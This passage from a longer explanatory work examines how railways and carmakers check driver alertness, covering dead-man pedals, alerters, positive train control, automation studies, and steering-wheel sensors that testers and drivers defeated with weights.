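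In a later, fuller account of the work, Peter and colleagues described interviews with about 50 train drivers, who said deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness was fairly common, especially on fast night trains that ran at a constant speed for hours. Operating the Sifa became instinctive within days and second nature within months. Some told of a driver with his eyes closed, snoring or with his head dropping, who still worked the pedal a few times before the horn first sounded. The interviews were informal, and the interviewers pressed less when a driver seemed to regard the subject as taboo. Drivers had reasons to play down their own sleepiness, so their stories are more likely to understate it than exaggerate it.

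Observations in the cab fitted this account. Most drivers released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp came on, and kept up the rhythm while concentrating on other work. A driver who releases the pedal every 15 seconds does so 1,920 times in eight hours at the controls. Older drivers complained of back and leg pain, and some blamed the pedal for their varicose veins.

Railway authorities gave little support for recording brain waves on locomotives, and there were also technical obstacles, so the researchers put a simulated Sifa in a car and had people drive monotonous routes at night. The drivers' brain waves and eye blinks showed periods of low vigilance, and their driving became markedly worse. Even people with no training on the Sifa still operated it satisfactorily. This is the most telling result for railways because it shows that someone can do the secondary task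 well while doing the main task badly.

In the laboratory, subjects sat for 160 minutes in a dark, soundproof chamber with their eyes closed and worked a real Sifa pedal connected to a simulator while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brain activity. In one recording, the EEG showed a large share of the slow waves found in deep drowsiness and light sleep, yet the subject released the pedal at fairly steady intervals of well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. In another, the subject was in light sleep when the lamp came on and stayed in it until after the horn had started.

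The recordings also show that a burst of faster brain activity, a sign of arousal, began shortly before a spontaneous release. Signs of wakefulness peaked several seconds afterwards and then often faded. Peter and colleagues concluded that people roused themselves briefly, in time with the Sifa's cycle, and then sank back, rather than operating the pedal during light sleep.

So a release may be good evidence that the driver was awake for a moment, but it is weak evidence that the driver stayed awake until the next one. A train at 120 km/h covers 500 metres in 15 seconds, which is enough to pass a signal. The brief arousals might help, since a driver who is roused four times a minute has at least four chances to notice something wrong. But the researchers thought subjects in these low states were extremely unlikely to react adequately to anything unexpected.

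Peter and colleagues presented sample laboratory recordings, without totals for a group of subjects, and said that their results did not yet permit general conclusions. The subjects had no train to drive, and a dark, silent chamber is much more sleep-inducing than a locomotive cab. The researchers had also tried several arrangements and chosen one that lowered vigilance but still allowed subjects to operate the pedal. The recordings therefore prove that the combination can occur, but not how often it occurs on a railway.

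The Sifa's regular cycle may have made this easier, because people can learn a rhythm. After serious accidents in which drivers fell asleep but the pedal kept working, East Germany's railway introduced a version with a light that came on at random times and distances.

### Three American collisions

The National Transportation Safety Board formed a similar suspicion after the Thompsontown collision of 1988. Besides its dead-man pedal, the locomotive had an audible warning linked to the signals, which the engineer had to acknowledge by pressing and releasing a pedal. After watching a demonstration, the sleep expert Donald Tepas concluded that the engineer could have done this in his sleep. The Board found that the engineer had rested for about two and a half hours in the 24 hours or so before the accident, and doubted that he had slept the whole time. Investigators had good grounds for thinking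 that he was asleep when he passed the stop signal, but Tepas's opinion does not establish that he acknowledged the warnings while asleep.

The Board proposed using a modern alerter, which it described in its 1989 letter to Conrail as a device that "cannot be defeated". It believed that such an alerter would have stopped the train. The next year, a train with a modern alerter ran past a stop signal.

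That collision happened near Sugar Valley, Georgia, at about 3:13 a.m. on August 9, 1990. A northbound Norfolk Southern freight train left a siding against a stop signal and struck a local freight train, killing three crew members. The northbound train's engineer survived and testified that the alerter had gone off about midway through the siding and that he had reset it. The event recorder showed that he then set the throttle to its sixth position, and it showed no further control movements before the collision.

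The National Transportation Safety Board used this gap to work out whether the engineer had reset the alerter. The alerter should have activated about 60 seconds after he last moved the throttle, and the train, averaging 27 mph, would have covered 2,376 feet in that time. If the collision was at least that far from where he moved the throttle, the alerter must have activated again. It had not stopped the train, so he had presumably reset it.

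The Board suggested how he could have done so without waking fully. The alerter's light flickered for about ten seconds before the sound began, and in a dark cab it was bright enough for a sleeper to see through closed eyelids. Tepas had advised that sleeping people can distinguish familiar lights and sounds and make reflex movements in response. The engineer might, for example, have touched the windscreen-wiper switch, which would have reset the timer.

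Each step is plausible, but the evidence weakens as the argument proceeds. The recorder showed that the engineer made none of the control movements it records. Investigators inferred from the timing and the distance that he reset the alerter. It is a further inference that he did so by reflex, and the wiper switch was only an illustration. The Board did not establish that he was asleep. It found that he was "asleep, distracted, or inattentive", and a man lost in thought could have reset the alerter with the same movement.

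The alerter at Sugar Valley was also stricter than the current rule requires. At 27 mph, the rule's formula allows about 89 seconds before the alarm, compared with the 60 seconds the Board used. With the longer interval, the alerter might not have activated a second time before the collision.

Two Canadian National freight trains collided head-on at Anding, Mississippi, at about 4:15 a.m. on July 10, 2005, killing all four crew members. The northbound train, which had no alerter, had passed a stop signal at about 45 mph. Its crew had been working about eleven and a half hours a night and sleeping about five and a half hours for at least three days. The National Transportation Safety Board judged that fatigue had most likely reduced their attention to the signals. It did not rule out distraction or other causes, because there was no cab voice recording and investigators could not obtain autopsies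 or toxicology samples.

The Board thought an alerter might have prevented this collision. The crew had about four minutes between first seeing the warning signal and passing the stop signal, and an alerter would have activated four or five times in that period. That matches the federal formula, since 240 seconds divided by a 53-second interval is about four and a half. The Board considered it unlikely that an engineer could reset the device that many times by reflex without becoming more aware.

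The Marburg recordings count against this argument, because they show people repeatedly operating a Sifa while drifting in and out of light sleep. The comparison is imperfect, because Sifa drivers pressed a pedal several times a minute and had learned to do it in rhythm. An alarm that comes once a minute is harder to anticipate and might wake a drowsy person more thoroughly. The Board cited no experiment that tested this, and its conclusion about Anding was suitably cautious. An alerter would at least have given the crew several alarms, and it would have stopped the train if neither man had responded.

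In 1989 the Board told Conrail that responding to an alerter should take more thought than a simple reflex. After the Sugar Valley collision, it asked the railroad industry to study whether such an alerter was feasible.

### Simulator trials with alert engineers

Published controlled trials have hardly tested how an American alerter performs with sleepy engineers. Rohter and Jacobius recruited 16 engineers from the Soo Line Railroad and put them in a full-scale locomotive simulator that showed film of track they normally worked on. Each was due to make four runs of about an hour and a half over two days. The researchers varied whether the cab had a new alerter and whether the engineer was rested. They scored each run out of 100 for braking, throttle use, forces within the train and signals at crossings.

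The average score was 79.8 with the alerter and 80.5 without it. Rested engineers averaged 80.2 and unrested ones 80.1. But unrested engineers set off more first-stage alarms, averaging 17.4 per run against 14.7 for rested ones. All of them responded in time, and the alerter never applied the brakes.

The alerter may have shown no effect on performance because few of the engineers were tired enough to need it. The original plan was to test people who had just come off duty and were already quite tired, but the engineers' interpretation of the law on working hours made that impossible. The researchers instead redefined "unrested" as having spent at least four hours at work or on a simulator, and four hours is less than half a normal shift. Rested and unrested engineers scored nearly the same, which is consistent with the unrested group not being very tired. Because there were no penalty stops,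 the trial also could not show what happens when an engineer fails to respond.

Of the 14 engineers who gave an opinion of the alerter, 11 approved of its light, two were indifferent and one disliked it. The one who disliked it thought it would not help an engineer who didn't care enough to stay awake and would only annoy one who did. He overlooked engineers who care but fall asleep anyway, like many of those in the accident reports.

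A more recent federal project looked for habituation, the gradual weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. In *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) had nine experienced engineers each drive a simulated freight train for four to six hours, and analysed the results for eight. If the engineers were becoming habituated to the alerter, they should have taken longer and longer to press its button, until an unfamiliar tone interrupted the habituation and made them quicker again. The researchers therefore played new tones during the run and compared responses to the alerter just before and just after each one.

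The engineers showed no sign of habituation. Across 288 button presses, they took an average of 3.66 seconds to respond. Their first response after a new tone averaged 3.75 seconds, slower than the 3.52-second average for the last response before it, but the difference was not statistically significant. No engineer let the alerter reach the penalty brake.

Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their study and recommended repeating it on working locomotives. Stray tones from an experimenter's computer, up to 13 per engineer, may have repeatedly interrupted habituation before it could develop. The engineers were also driving an unfamiliar route under unfamiliar rules while researchers watched, and several reported feeling more attentive than usual.

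The alerter in this simulator began with a silent five-second visual countdown, and the study measured response times from the start of that countdown. The average response time was 3.66 seconds, so many engineers probably responded before there was any sound. The study was meant to examine habituation to sounds, but it seems to have measured, in large part, how quickly engineers noticed the countdown.

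More fundamentally, habituation and reflexive responding are different problems. A habituated engineer responds slowly or not at all, but one with a well-practised reflex may respond quickly and reliably without thinking about what the alarm means, and so would do well in this study. Ozdemir and colleagues describe research by Pasquini and colleagues on Italian railways, where a driver missed a stop signal although he had to press a button to acknowledge a warning about it. Many experienced Italian drivers kept a finger on the button, ready to silence the warning as soon as it sounded, and many pressed it without looking at the display that explained it, so their response times could not have shown that they were inattentive.

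The American engineers' reactions to the new tones weakly support the same conclusion. The researchers had asked them to press a separate button whenever they heard one. The engineers missed nine of the 68 planned tones, although every alerter activation ended without a penalty. The comparison favours the alerter, because its alarm continues until someone responds or the train brakes, while a new tone was easy to miss among the other sounds in the cab. Even so, the result suggests that an engineer can avoid every alerter penalty and still fail to act on other signals.

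### How much a response proves

Even a device that drowsy drivers fail more often than alert ones may reveal little when they pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that one driver in five is drowsy at a given moment, that drowsy drivers respond to the alerter 90 percent of the time, and that alert drivers respond 99 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a driver who has just responded is drowsy:

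- P(drowsy, given a response) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.185

Before the response the chance was 20 percent, and afterwards it is 18.5 percent. The response has told an observer almost nothing, because drowsy and alert drivers nearly always produce it. A missed response is much more informative:

- P(drowsy, given no response) = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.714

These figures justify stopping a train when its driver doesn't respond to the alerter, but they give little reason to trust a driver who does. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), which introduced the freight rule, described the alerter as a device intended to verify that the engineer "remains vigilant and capable" of doing the job. But the agency expected the alerter requirement to save only about $2.3 million through fewer accidents over 20 years, at a cost of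 about $4.5 million, both in discounted terms. Most freight locomotives already had alerters, so these estimates cover only the effect of extending and testing them, not the value of alerters as a whole.

A run of responses could in theory be much stronger evidence of alertness than a single one. If each response were an independent trial, five in a row would reduce the chance of drowsiness in the example from 20 percent to about 13 percent, and 60 in a row, or an hour of regular responses at 40 mph, would reduce it to less than 0.1 percent.

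But a drowsy driver's responses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose instead that 90 percent of drowsy drivers respond every time out of habit and the rest never respond, and that 99 percent of alert drivers always respond and the rest never do. The first response still reduces the chance of drowsiness to 18.5 percent, but the next 59 do not change it. Real drivers presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The Board's argument about Anding holds only if they are closer to independence, but the steady rhythm of the Marburg subjects suggests that some are closer to responding purely out of habit.

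## Positive train control and supervising the train instead of the driver

An alerter tests only whether the driver responds, so the railway has to assume that a driver who responds will also obey the signals. Positive train control (PTC) avoids that assumption by comparing the train's position and speed with how far and how fast it may go, and applying the brakes if it is about to exceed either limit. This calculation does not depend on the driver's condition, so passengers get the same protection whether the driver is alert, distracted or incapacitated.

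At Waterfall, a system of this kind would have braked the train soon after it passed 75 km/h on the straight, regardless of how the driver's legs were resting.

### From position to penalty brake

A computer on the locomotive first has to locate the train. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control in 49 CFR Part 236* (2022), the large American freight railroads use satellite positioning and radio. Most railroads on the Northeast Corridor, the passenger route between Washington and Boston, use radio and transponders, which are electronic markers along the track.

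The computer also needs the train's movement authority, meaning the stretch of track the train has permission to occupy. That stretch might end at a stop signal or at the edge of a work zone. Finally, the computer needs the speed limits ahead, including temporary ones.

From these it calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time. If the train slows at a constant rate *a*, its stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*² ÷ 2*a*. Freight trains brake gently. With an assumed deceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared on level track, the distances are

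- at 30 mph (13.4 m/s): 13.4² ÷ 0.4 ≈ 450 metres
- at 60 mph (26.8 m/s): 26.8² ÷ 0.4 ≈ 1,800 metres

On a 1 percent descent, gravity cancels about half of the assumed deceleration, so the stop from 60 mph takes about 3,500 metres. If the train only has to slow to a lower speed *u*, the distance is (*v*² − *u*²) ÷ 2*a*, so slowing from 60 to 30 mph on level track takes about 1,350 metres.

The brakes also need time to take hold, because a change in air pressure has to travel the length of the train. The engineer should have a chance to act before the computer does. Suppose also that the brakes take 10 seconds to work and the warning comes 15 seconds before the computer would apply them. At 60 mph, the engineer gets a warning about 2,470 metres before a stop signal. He keeps control of the train if he brakes hard enough; otherwise, the computer applies the penalty brake about 2,070 metres before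 the signal.

PTC can still make both kinds of error. It will stop some trains that the driver was handling properly if its designer assumes weak brakes, and let some trains run past the signal if the designer assumes strong ones. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues analysed data from working systems in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (2026) and noted that PTC can significantly disrupt a railroad when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily. But engineers can measure a train's braking performance directly and improve the estimate, which nobody can do with a driver's attention.

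### What the law requires

Congress required PTC on many lines in 2008, after a freight train and a commuter train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Railroads choose the technology, but it must "reliably and functionally prevent" collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, unauthorised entry into an established work zone, and movement through a switch in the wrong position.

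The rules allow one class of system, a "non-vital overlay" on existing signals, to count as working "reliably" if the railroad shows that it removes at least 80 percent of the risk from accidents that PTC could prevent.

By the end of 2020, PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it, or about 41 percent of the US network. These are mainly lines with regular passenger trains and heavily used freight lines that carry certain hazardous materials. METRO Magazine's *Feds Propose Amendments to PTC to Establish Strict Safety Standards* (2024) put the total at nearly 59,000 miles.

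### Collisions at 56 mph and 13 mph

Shortly before 2 a.m. on January 17, 1999, several Conrail freight trains were following one another through dense fog near Bryan, Ohio. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Involving Three Consolidated Rail Corporation Freight Trains Operating in Fog* (2001), the engineer of one train, TV-7, had slowed down because he could not see the signals until he was about 100 feet away. The train behind, Mail-9, was going 56 mph, fast enough to cover 100 feet in 1.2 seconds. Mail-9 passed a signal that required it to stop and then proceed at no more than 20 mph, but it did not slow down. It hit the back of TV-7, which was moving at 8 mph. The wreckage struck a third train on the next track, and Mail-9's engineer and conductor died.

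The Board attributed the collision to the crew's failure to obey the signals, and said the lack of a backup system that would have helped alert them contributed. PTC would have prevented the collision at 56 mph by forcing Mail-9 to stop or slow to 20 mph, whether the crew had missed the signals in the fog or had stopped looking for them. But a train that is allowed to pass a stop signal at low speed can still catch up with the train ahead, and its crew then has to see that train in time to stop.

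American railroads call this way of running "restricted speed." The engineer must be able to stop within half the distance he can see and must not exceed 20 mph. PTC enforces the 20 mph ceiling, or 15 mph on some railroads, but it does not measure how far the engineer can see.

On March 2, 2024, a train travelling at 13 mph, where restricted speed should have applied, struck a standing train and derailed three cars. The derailed cars blocked the next track, where a third train hit them, derailing three locomotives and six more freight cars. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists this among seven recent collisions, based on preliminary findings.

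The stopping formula shows why 13 mph can be too fast. If the engineer can see a distance *R*, the train must stop within *R* ÷ 2, so its speed must not exceed √(*aR*). With the same assumed deceleration, and ignoring any delay before the brakes act,

- with a clear view of 400 metres: √(0.2 × 400) ≈ 8.9 m/s, or 20 mph
- with a clear view of 100 metres: √(0.2 × 100) ≈ 4.5 m/s, or 10 mph

At 13 mph, an engineer would need to see about 170 metres ahead. PTC would not have intervened if he could see only 100.

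Five of the seven trains in the advisory were moving at 20 mph or less. The other two were moving at 27 and 30 mph, above the limit PTC is supposed to enforce, and the advisory does not state whether PTC was working on them. The Federal Railroad Administration believes that some crews rely on the speed PTC enforces instead of judging a safe speed. If so, PTC has made them less careful about a judgment it still leaves to them. The agency bases this belief on investigations and field observations and doesn't compare these crews with crews running without PTC, so the size of the effect is unknown.

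### Where the protection stops

Most PTC systems depend on the existing signals to detect other trains. The signals use track circuits, which detect a train when its wheels connect the two rails electrically. If a circuit fails to detect a standing train, the signal behind it may show that the line is clear, and PTC may let another train hit the standing train. PTC protects a work zone only where the dispatcher has entered it. The Federal Railroad Administration knows of a track worker who requested protection on the wrong main track.

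None of the four legal requirements for positive train control covers a car stuck on a level crossing. *Greener Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* reports that crossing collisions have fallen by 37 percent since 2000 but are still too frequent. An attentive engineer can sound the horn and brake early, but a freight train that needs more than a mile to stop from 60 mph will often hit the car anyway.

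PTC can also fail, or a crew can cut it out, which disconnects it from the brakes. Since 2023, a train has not been allowed to set out on a line that requires PTC unless its own system is working. If the system then fails, the train may continue under speed restrictions to the next designated repair point. Until then, the crew must obey every signal and speed limit without PTC as a backup. In October 2024 the agency proposed changes to the rules for running without PTC, METRO Magazine reported.

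Railroads must tell the Federal Railroad Administration every quarter how often PTC fails to start up, how often crews cut it out and how often it malfunctions. They also report how often PTC braked a train and can reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident. The agency's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains how these figures are used to find unreliable equipment and direct inspections, but gives no national totals. Even with totals, the count of prevented accidents would be hard to interpret, because someone has to judge what the engineer would have done if PTC had not braked.

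### How automation changes what engineers notice

Well before Congress required PTC, researchers worried about its effect on crews. In 1999 the Federal Railroad Administration asked Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey to investigate a "reliance effect", in which crews depend too much on the automation, and a "distraction effect", in which monitoring it takes their attention from other work.

The most detailed experiments concern automation that drives the train, which goes further than PTC. Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, trained 12 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six hours each on a simulated high-speed train. Each then drove three sessions of about three hours. In one session the student controlled the speed by hand. In another, cruise control held a speed the student chose, and a second system could stop the train accurately at stations.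 In the third, an autopilot did all the normal driving. Occasionally a brake reservoir lost pressure, a motor cut out or a car got stuck on a crossing, and the researchers timed the student's response.

| Average response time (seconds) | Manual | Cruise control | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | 22.8 | 32.7 | 22.0 |
| Motor failure | 11.4 | 20.1 | 12.7 |
| Car on crossing | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

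Responses to brake and motor failures were much more variable with cruise control than by hand or with the autopilot. The slowest response to a brake failure took 119 seconds with cruise control, against 62 seconds by hand. Lanzilotta and Sheridan attribute the difference to students looking at the instrument panel less when using cruise control, because they no longer had to keep checking the speedometer but still had to look outside for the places where they should change speed. With the autopilot, they had little to do except look for faults.

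This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from response times and did not track where the students looked. The statistical test they used to compare variability can also give misleading results when the data include a few extreme values, as these did. They did not test whether the average responses to brake and motor failures differed. There was no sign of a difference at the crossings, perhaps because cars could get stuck only at a few places that the students already knew.

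Nine of the 12 students said they were least aware of the situation when using the autopilot, yet on average they responded to equipment faults about as quickly as when driving by hand.

Marinakos (1997), in *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability*, made the job duller. Twelve people, mostly students, each drove for about 45 minutes in each of the three modes, with an average of only two motor or bearing faults per trip. A motor fault lasted 12 seconds and a bearing fault 20 seconds, and anyone who had not responded by then had missed it. In the first, second and final thirds of the trip, the drivers detected

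- with the autopilot: 89, 78 and 78 percent of faults
- with cruise control: 67, 67 and 60 percent
- by hand: 89, 70 and 67 percent

These percentages suggest that the autopilot helped people keep watching, but they are based on very few faults. Across the whole trip, drivers caught 22 of 27 faults with the autopilot and 21 of 28 by hand. Each third of the trip contained only nine or ten faults per mode, so one more miss would lower a percentage by about ten points. The finding that cruise control came last is somewhat more credible because it appeared in both experiments.

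Marinakos also froze the simulation at random moments and asked the drivers what the train was doing. Their answers about speed were least accurate when the autopilot was controlling it. When a car blocked a crossing, drivers stopped further short of it under manual control than in either automated mode. One driver using cruise control and another using the autopilot hit the car. Marinakos excluded those two from the stopping-distance comparison, which, if anything, makes automation look better than it was. One participant described having to jump from passive to active driving and grab the controls.

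A person may be better at spotting faults when automation drives the train but worse at taking over. Evidence that drivers notice a fault therefore doesn't show that they can bring the train under control.

It is uncertain how far this applies to PTC, because under PTC alone the engineer still drives. His job is closest to the manual condition, with a computer that can correct his mistakes. But many American freight engineers also use Trip Optimizer, a General Electric system that can control a train's speed automatically, and when they do, their work is more like the automated conditions.

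The Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) describes ten simulator sessions with three professional engineers. One engineer overlooked a request from Trip Optimizer for track information and then did not notice that the system had switched to manual. In other sessions, an engineer failed to stop before a crossing as instructed, and one exceeded a speed limit by 40 percent. PTC was not in use during any of these errors, and it would have prevented the speeding. The sessions therefore show mistakes that PTC could catch or miss, but not whether PTC makes engineers less attentive. The researchers recommended studying what happens if PTC switches off without the crew noticing, since the engineer might still be relying on it.

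A later study was better designed to answer the question. Sixteen crews of professional engineers and conductors drove the same 17-mile stretch with and without automation (either PTC or Trip Optimizer), according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Browse Research*, which describes the method but not the results. Brooks, Subrahmaniyan and colleagues (2017) reported in *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation Effectiveness in Rail* that appropriate automation can improve engineers' vigilance. That study came from General Electric, which makes Trip Optimizer, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

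### What a safe journey proves

When PTC is working, a train can finish its journey safely even if the engineer was not in control. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trip includes 20 signals or speed limits that require braking. An attentive engineer almost always obeys all 20, while an inattentive one obeys each 90 percent of the time. Without PTC, the inattentive engineer completes the trip without a violation only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), so a clean trip is fairly good evidence of attention. If PTC corrects every mistake, both engineers always have a clean trip, so a clean trip is no longer evidence that the engineer was attentive.

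The record of warnings and enforcements is more informative. An enforcement suggests that the engineer failed to act, although it might be a false alarm. But an engineer who brakes only after each warning will never trigger an enforcement, and may look as good in the statistics as one who watches the line. To tell them apart, a railroad would have to check whether the engineer usually began braking before the warning. Even that would not show whether he was following the signals outside or a display in the cab.

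One reply is that passengers need a safe train, not proof that somebody was controlling it. This argument is strong for the hazards PTC covers, even if PTC makes engineers much less careful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer without PTC makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000. With PTC, he relies on it so heavily that his error rate rises to one trip in 100, but PTC is out of action on only one trip in 100. If his errors and the PTC outages are independent, an error goes uncorrected on one trip in 10,000, so passengers are still ten times safer than they were without PTC.

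The same calculation gives a worse result for hazards that PTC doesn't protect against. If reliance on PTC also makes the engineer ten times more likely to miss a standing train at restricted speed, that risk becomes ten times greater. PTC failures and human errors are also probably not entirely independent, since an engineer who doesn't notice that PTC has switched off may keep driving as if it were working.

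Supervising the train works best when designers can specify in advance what the train must not do and can measure whether it is about to do it. A speed limit or the end of a movement authority meets both conditions, but the safe speed on a foggy track behind a standing train does not, because it depends on what the engineer can see. American regulators are still interested in whether engineers are paying attention. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* describes simulator research from 2022 to 2024 on systems that use cameras and other sensors to watch engineers for signs of fatigue and inattention, including systems of the kind already used in cars.

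## Steering-wheel sensors and the weights that fooled them

Unlike a railway, which can specify in advance the few things a train must not do, a carmaker can't list everything a car might meet on a road. Partial automation, or Level 2, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but depends on the driver to notice whatever the software misses. The driver sometimes has only seconds to act, because the system can switch itself off in a situation it can't handle. *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), an article in the newspaper 法治日报, cites an industry ministry official as saying that 70.5 percent of new cars sold in China in 2026 had Level 2 systems.

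Supervising such a car is the kind of monitoring that Mackworth's radar operators found hard, so carmakers needed a way to check that the driver was still involved. Most began with the steering wheel. Electric power steering already measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, so checking for hands required little new hardware.

### Torque and touch

A torque sensor registers the force on the rim multiplied by its distance from the wheel's centre. Suppose that a relaxed hand presses down on one side of the rim with the weight of half a kilogram, 18 centimetres from the centre. Then the torque is

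- with one hand on the wheel: 0.5 × 9.8 × 0.18 ≈ 0.9 newton-metres
- with a second hand resting equally on the other side: 0.9 − 0.9 = 0
- with a half-kilogram bag in place of the one hand: 0.9 newton-metres

A driver holding the wheel evenly with both hands may get a warning, while a bag hanging from one side may not. A designer could look for the small corrections that real hands make, but a driver has few to make when the car steers itself.

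A capacitive sensor detects touch instead. The rim holds a small electric charge, and a hand changes how much it can hold because skin conducts electricity. The driver doesn't have to turn the wheel, so this sensor should give fewer false alarms when the driver holds it lightly. It is also harder to defeat with an ordinary weight. But it detects a sleeping driver's hand too, so touch is evidence only that the driver is present.

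### From reminder to lockout

When the sensor has registered no hand for a while, most cars begin with a mild reminder and make it stronger. A gentle start annoys drivers less and is less likely to startle them into swerving. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded the full sequence in Tesla Model 3s from 2020 running Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. It had four phases:

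- a small icon of grey hands, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, all silent and lasting up to about 15 seconds
- red hands, faster flashing and a short tone, for up to about 10 seconds
- two short tones
- a continuous tone, while the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive

The sequence could skip phases, and three times it jumped from the first to the last. The longest sequence lasted 37.9 seconds, long enough for a car holding 60 mph to travel more than half a mile. Most systems, including those of other makers, keep steering during the slowdown because a driver who has ignored every alarm may be unable to steer.

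Slowing the car resembles a penalty brake, but the locomotives described earlier have no equivalent of the lockout. The lockout takes away the convenience the driver was misusing, which a railway can't do to an engineer who still has to drive the train. Autopilot also resembled an alerter in the responses it accepted, since drivers could turn a dial on the steering wheel or press the indicator stalk instead of moving the wheel.

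### An empty driver's seat

In April 2021 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2021) showed that these checks did not ensure anyone was in the driver's seat. Jake Fisher, its head of car testing, sat in the driver's seat of a Tesla Model Y on top of a buckled seat belt, because Autopilot would disengage if the belt came undone while the car was moving. A colleague sat in the back. On a closed half-mile track, Fisher engaged Autopilot, stopped the car with its speed dial and put a small weighted chain on the wheel. He then slid across to the passenger seat without opening a door and used the dial to start the car moving again. It drove up and down the lane repeatedly without a warning. Safety crews stood by, and the testers kept the speed to 30 mph or less.

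Autopilot used the belt, the doors and the torque on the wheel as proxies for a driver's presence, but each gave the reading the system required with nobody in the seat. The seat contained a weight sensor for the airbag and the belt warning, but Autopilot did not use it. Fisher and his colleague Kelly Funkhouser suggested that Autopilot should at least use that sensor.

The Tesla news site Teslarati argued in *Consumer Reports' Tesla Autopilot stunt crossed a line* that the test had shown the opposite of what the testers claimed, because fooling the car had taken a very determined driver and an elaborate procedure. It added that a sack of potatoes would defeat a seat sensor, that some other trick would defeat a camera, and that people have always been able to send a car off without a driver by putting a brick on the accelerator.

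Consumer Reports answered that carmakers should design against dangerous uses they can foresee. The brick comparison also overlooks the effect of automation. An ordinary car with a brick on its accelerator soon runs off the road, so few people are tempted to try it, but a car that steers itself may carry an absent driver for miles. The only elaborate part of the procedure was leaving the seat. A driver could silence the reminders with one small weight, and might do so merely because they were annoying. That driver might stay in the seat and intend to watch the road, but would have no working alarm if he fell asleep.

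### Seventeen makes of car

Four months later the American magazine *Car and Driver* tried similar tricks on 17 vehicles, most of them from different makers. *Turns Out You Can Trick All Driver-Assist Systems, Not Just Tesla's* (Oliva, 2021) summarises the results. The testers set each car to 60 mph with lane-centring on and began by unbuckling the driver's seat belt. A few makes, including Subaru, cancelled all driver assistance at once, and the Tesla and the Cadillac braked to a halt. The rest did nothing, according to CleanTechnica's *Tricking Driver-Assist Systems On 17 Vehicles* (2021).

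Next the testers took their hands off the wheel. The Cadillac, Ford, Volvo, Toyota and Lexus systems shut down within 21 seconds. Hyundai's took 91 seconds, during which the car covered a mile and a half. When the testers strapped an ankle weight to the wheel and repeated the test, most of the cars kept going. The weight did not work on the BMW or the Mercedes, whose wheels sensed touch. The Cadillac allowed hands-free driving and monitored the driver with an infrared camera, which the testers fooled by other means.

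Finally, the testers moved to the passenger seat and got every car to run with no one in the driver's seat, though most also needed a weight on that seat. Carscoops reported that the Cadillac kept going for only 18 seconds.

These results support Teslarati's prediction that a heavy object would defeat a seat sensor and a trick would defeat a camera. They don't support its conclusion that no monitoring would be enough, because some cars were much harder to fool than others. A driver who has to find a second weight, or who gets only 18 seconds, has less reason to try. The results are weaker evidence of which sensors work best, because only two makes had touch-sensing wheels, and although an ankle weight didn't fool those, something else might have.

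### Selling the weight

By then drivers could buy a weight made for the purpose, the Autopilot Buddy, which cost $199 and fitted a Tesla's steering wheel. Electrek reported that Tesla bloggers and YouTubers promoted it and that it became fairly popular. Its maker advertised it as a "nag reduction device", treating a reminder that might save the buyer's life as a nuisance. According to InsideEVs, an orange jammed into the wheel had the same effect in older Teslas, until Tesla dealt with the problem in later models.

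In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered the maker to end all marketing, sales and distribution of the device in the country and gave it ten days to certify that it had done so (NHTSA, 2018). The agency had authority because it regulates car accessories as well as cars. Green (2018) noted in *Safety Agency Orders Firm to Stop Selling Tesla Warning Reduction Feature* that Tesla supported the order.

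An order against one company could do little to stop sales of a product that is only a shaped weight. All About Industries reported that similar weights were still sold online in China in 2026. A man named Wang, who had been drinking, used one to imitate a hand's grip on the wheel, switched on the driving assistance, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, where passers-by found him, China Daily (2026) reported. In September 2025 a court in Zhejiang province jailed and fined him. In February 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, made this a guiding case, which sets a standard for courts nationwide. Drivers remain liable when they use assistance systems, even if they have left the driver's seat, according to Caixin Global (2026).

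Wang did on a public road what Consumer Reports had done on a track, so the scenario was realistic enough for a designer to consider. With the weight attached, the car could not detect whether Wang was drunk, asleep or dead, because none of these would have changed the force on the wheel.

Chinese police have since started looking for the weights. During the October 2026 national holiday, officers in several places checked steering wheels at toll stations, fined offenders 200 yuan and gave them three penalty points, according to *脱手五秒就报警* (2026) by the car columnist 车德钢. Police can also catch drivers without relying on the sensor, by watching them from outside the car. In July a police drone near Shanghai caught a man using his phone with both hands off the wheel, according to Internet Info Agency's *Driver Fined for Using Phone with Hands Off Wheel* (2026). By December drivers in the city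 were reporting fines based on photographs from cameras above the road, according to the technology site IT之家's *上海交警开始利用摄像头查处“使用辅助驾驶时双手脱离方向盘”* (2026). A weight doesn't help when a camera has a view of the driver's hands, but a roadside camera has that view only for a moment.

### Crashes by drivers who passed the check

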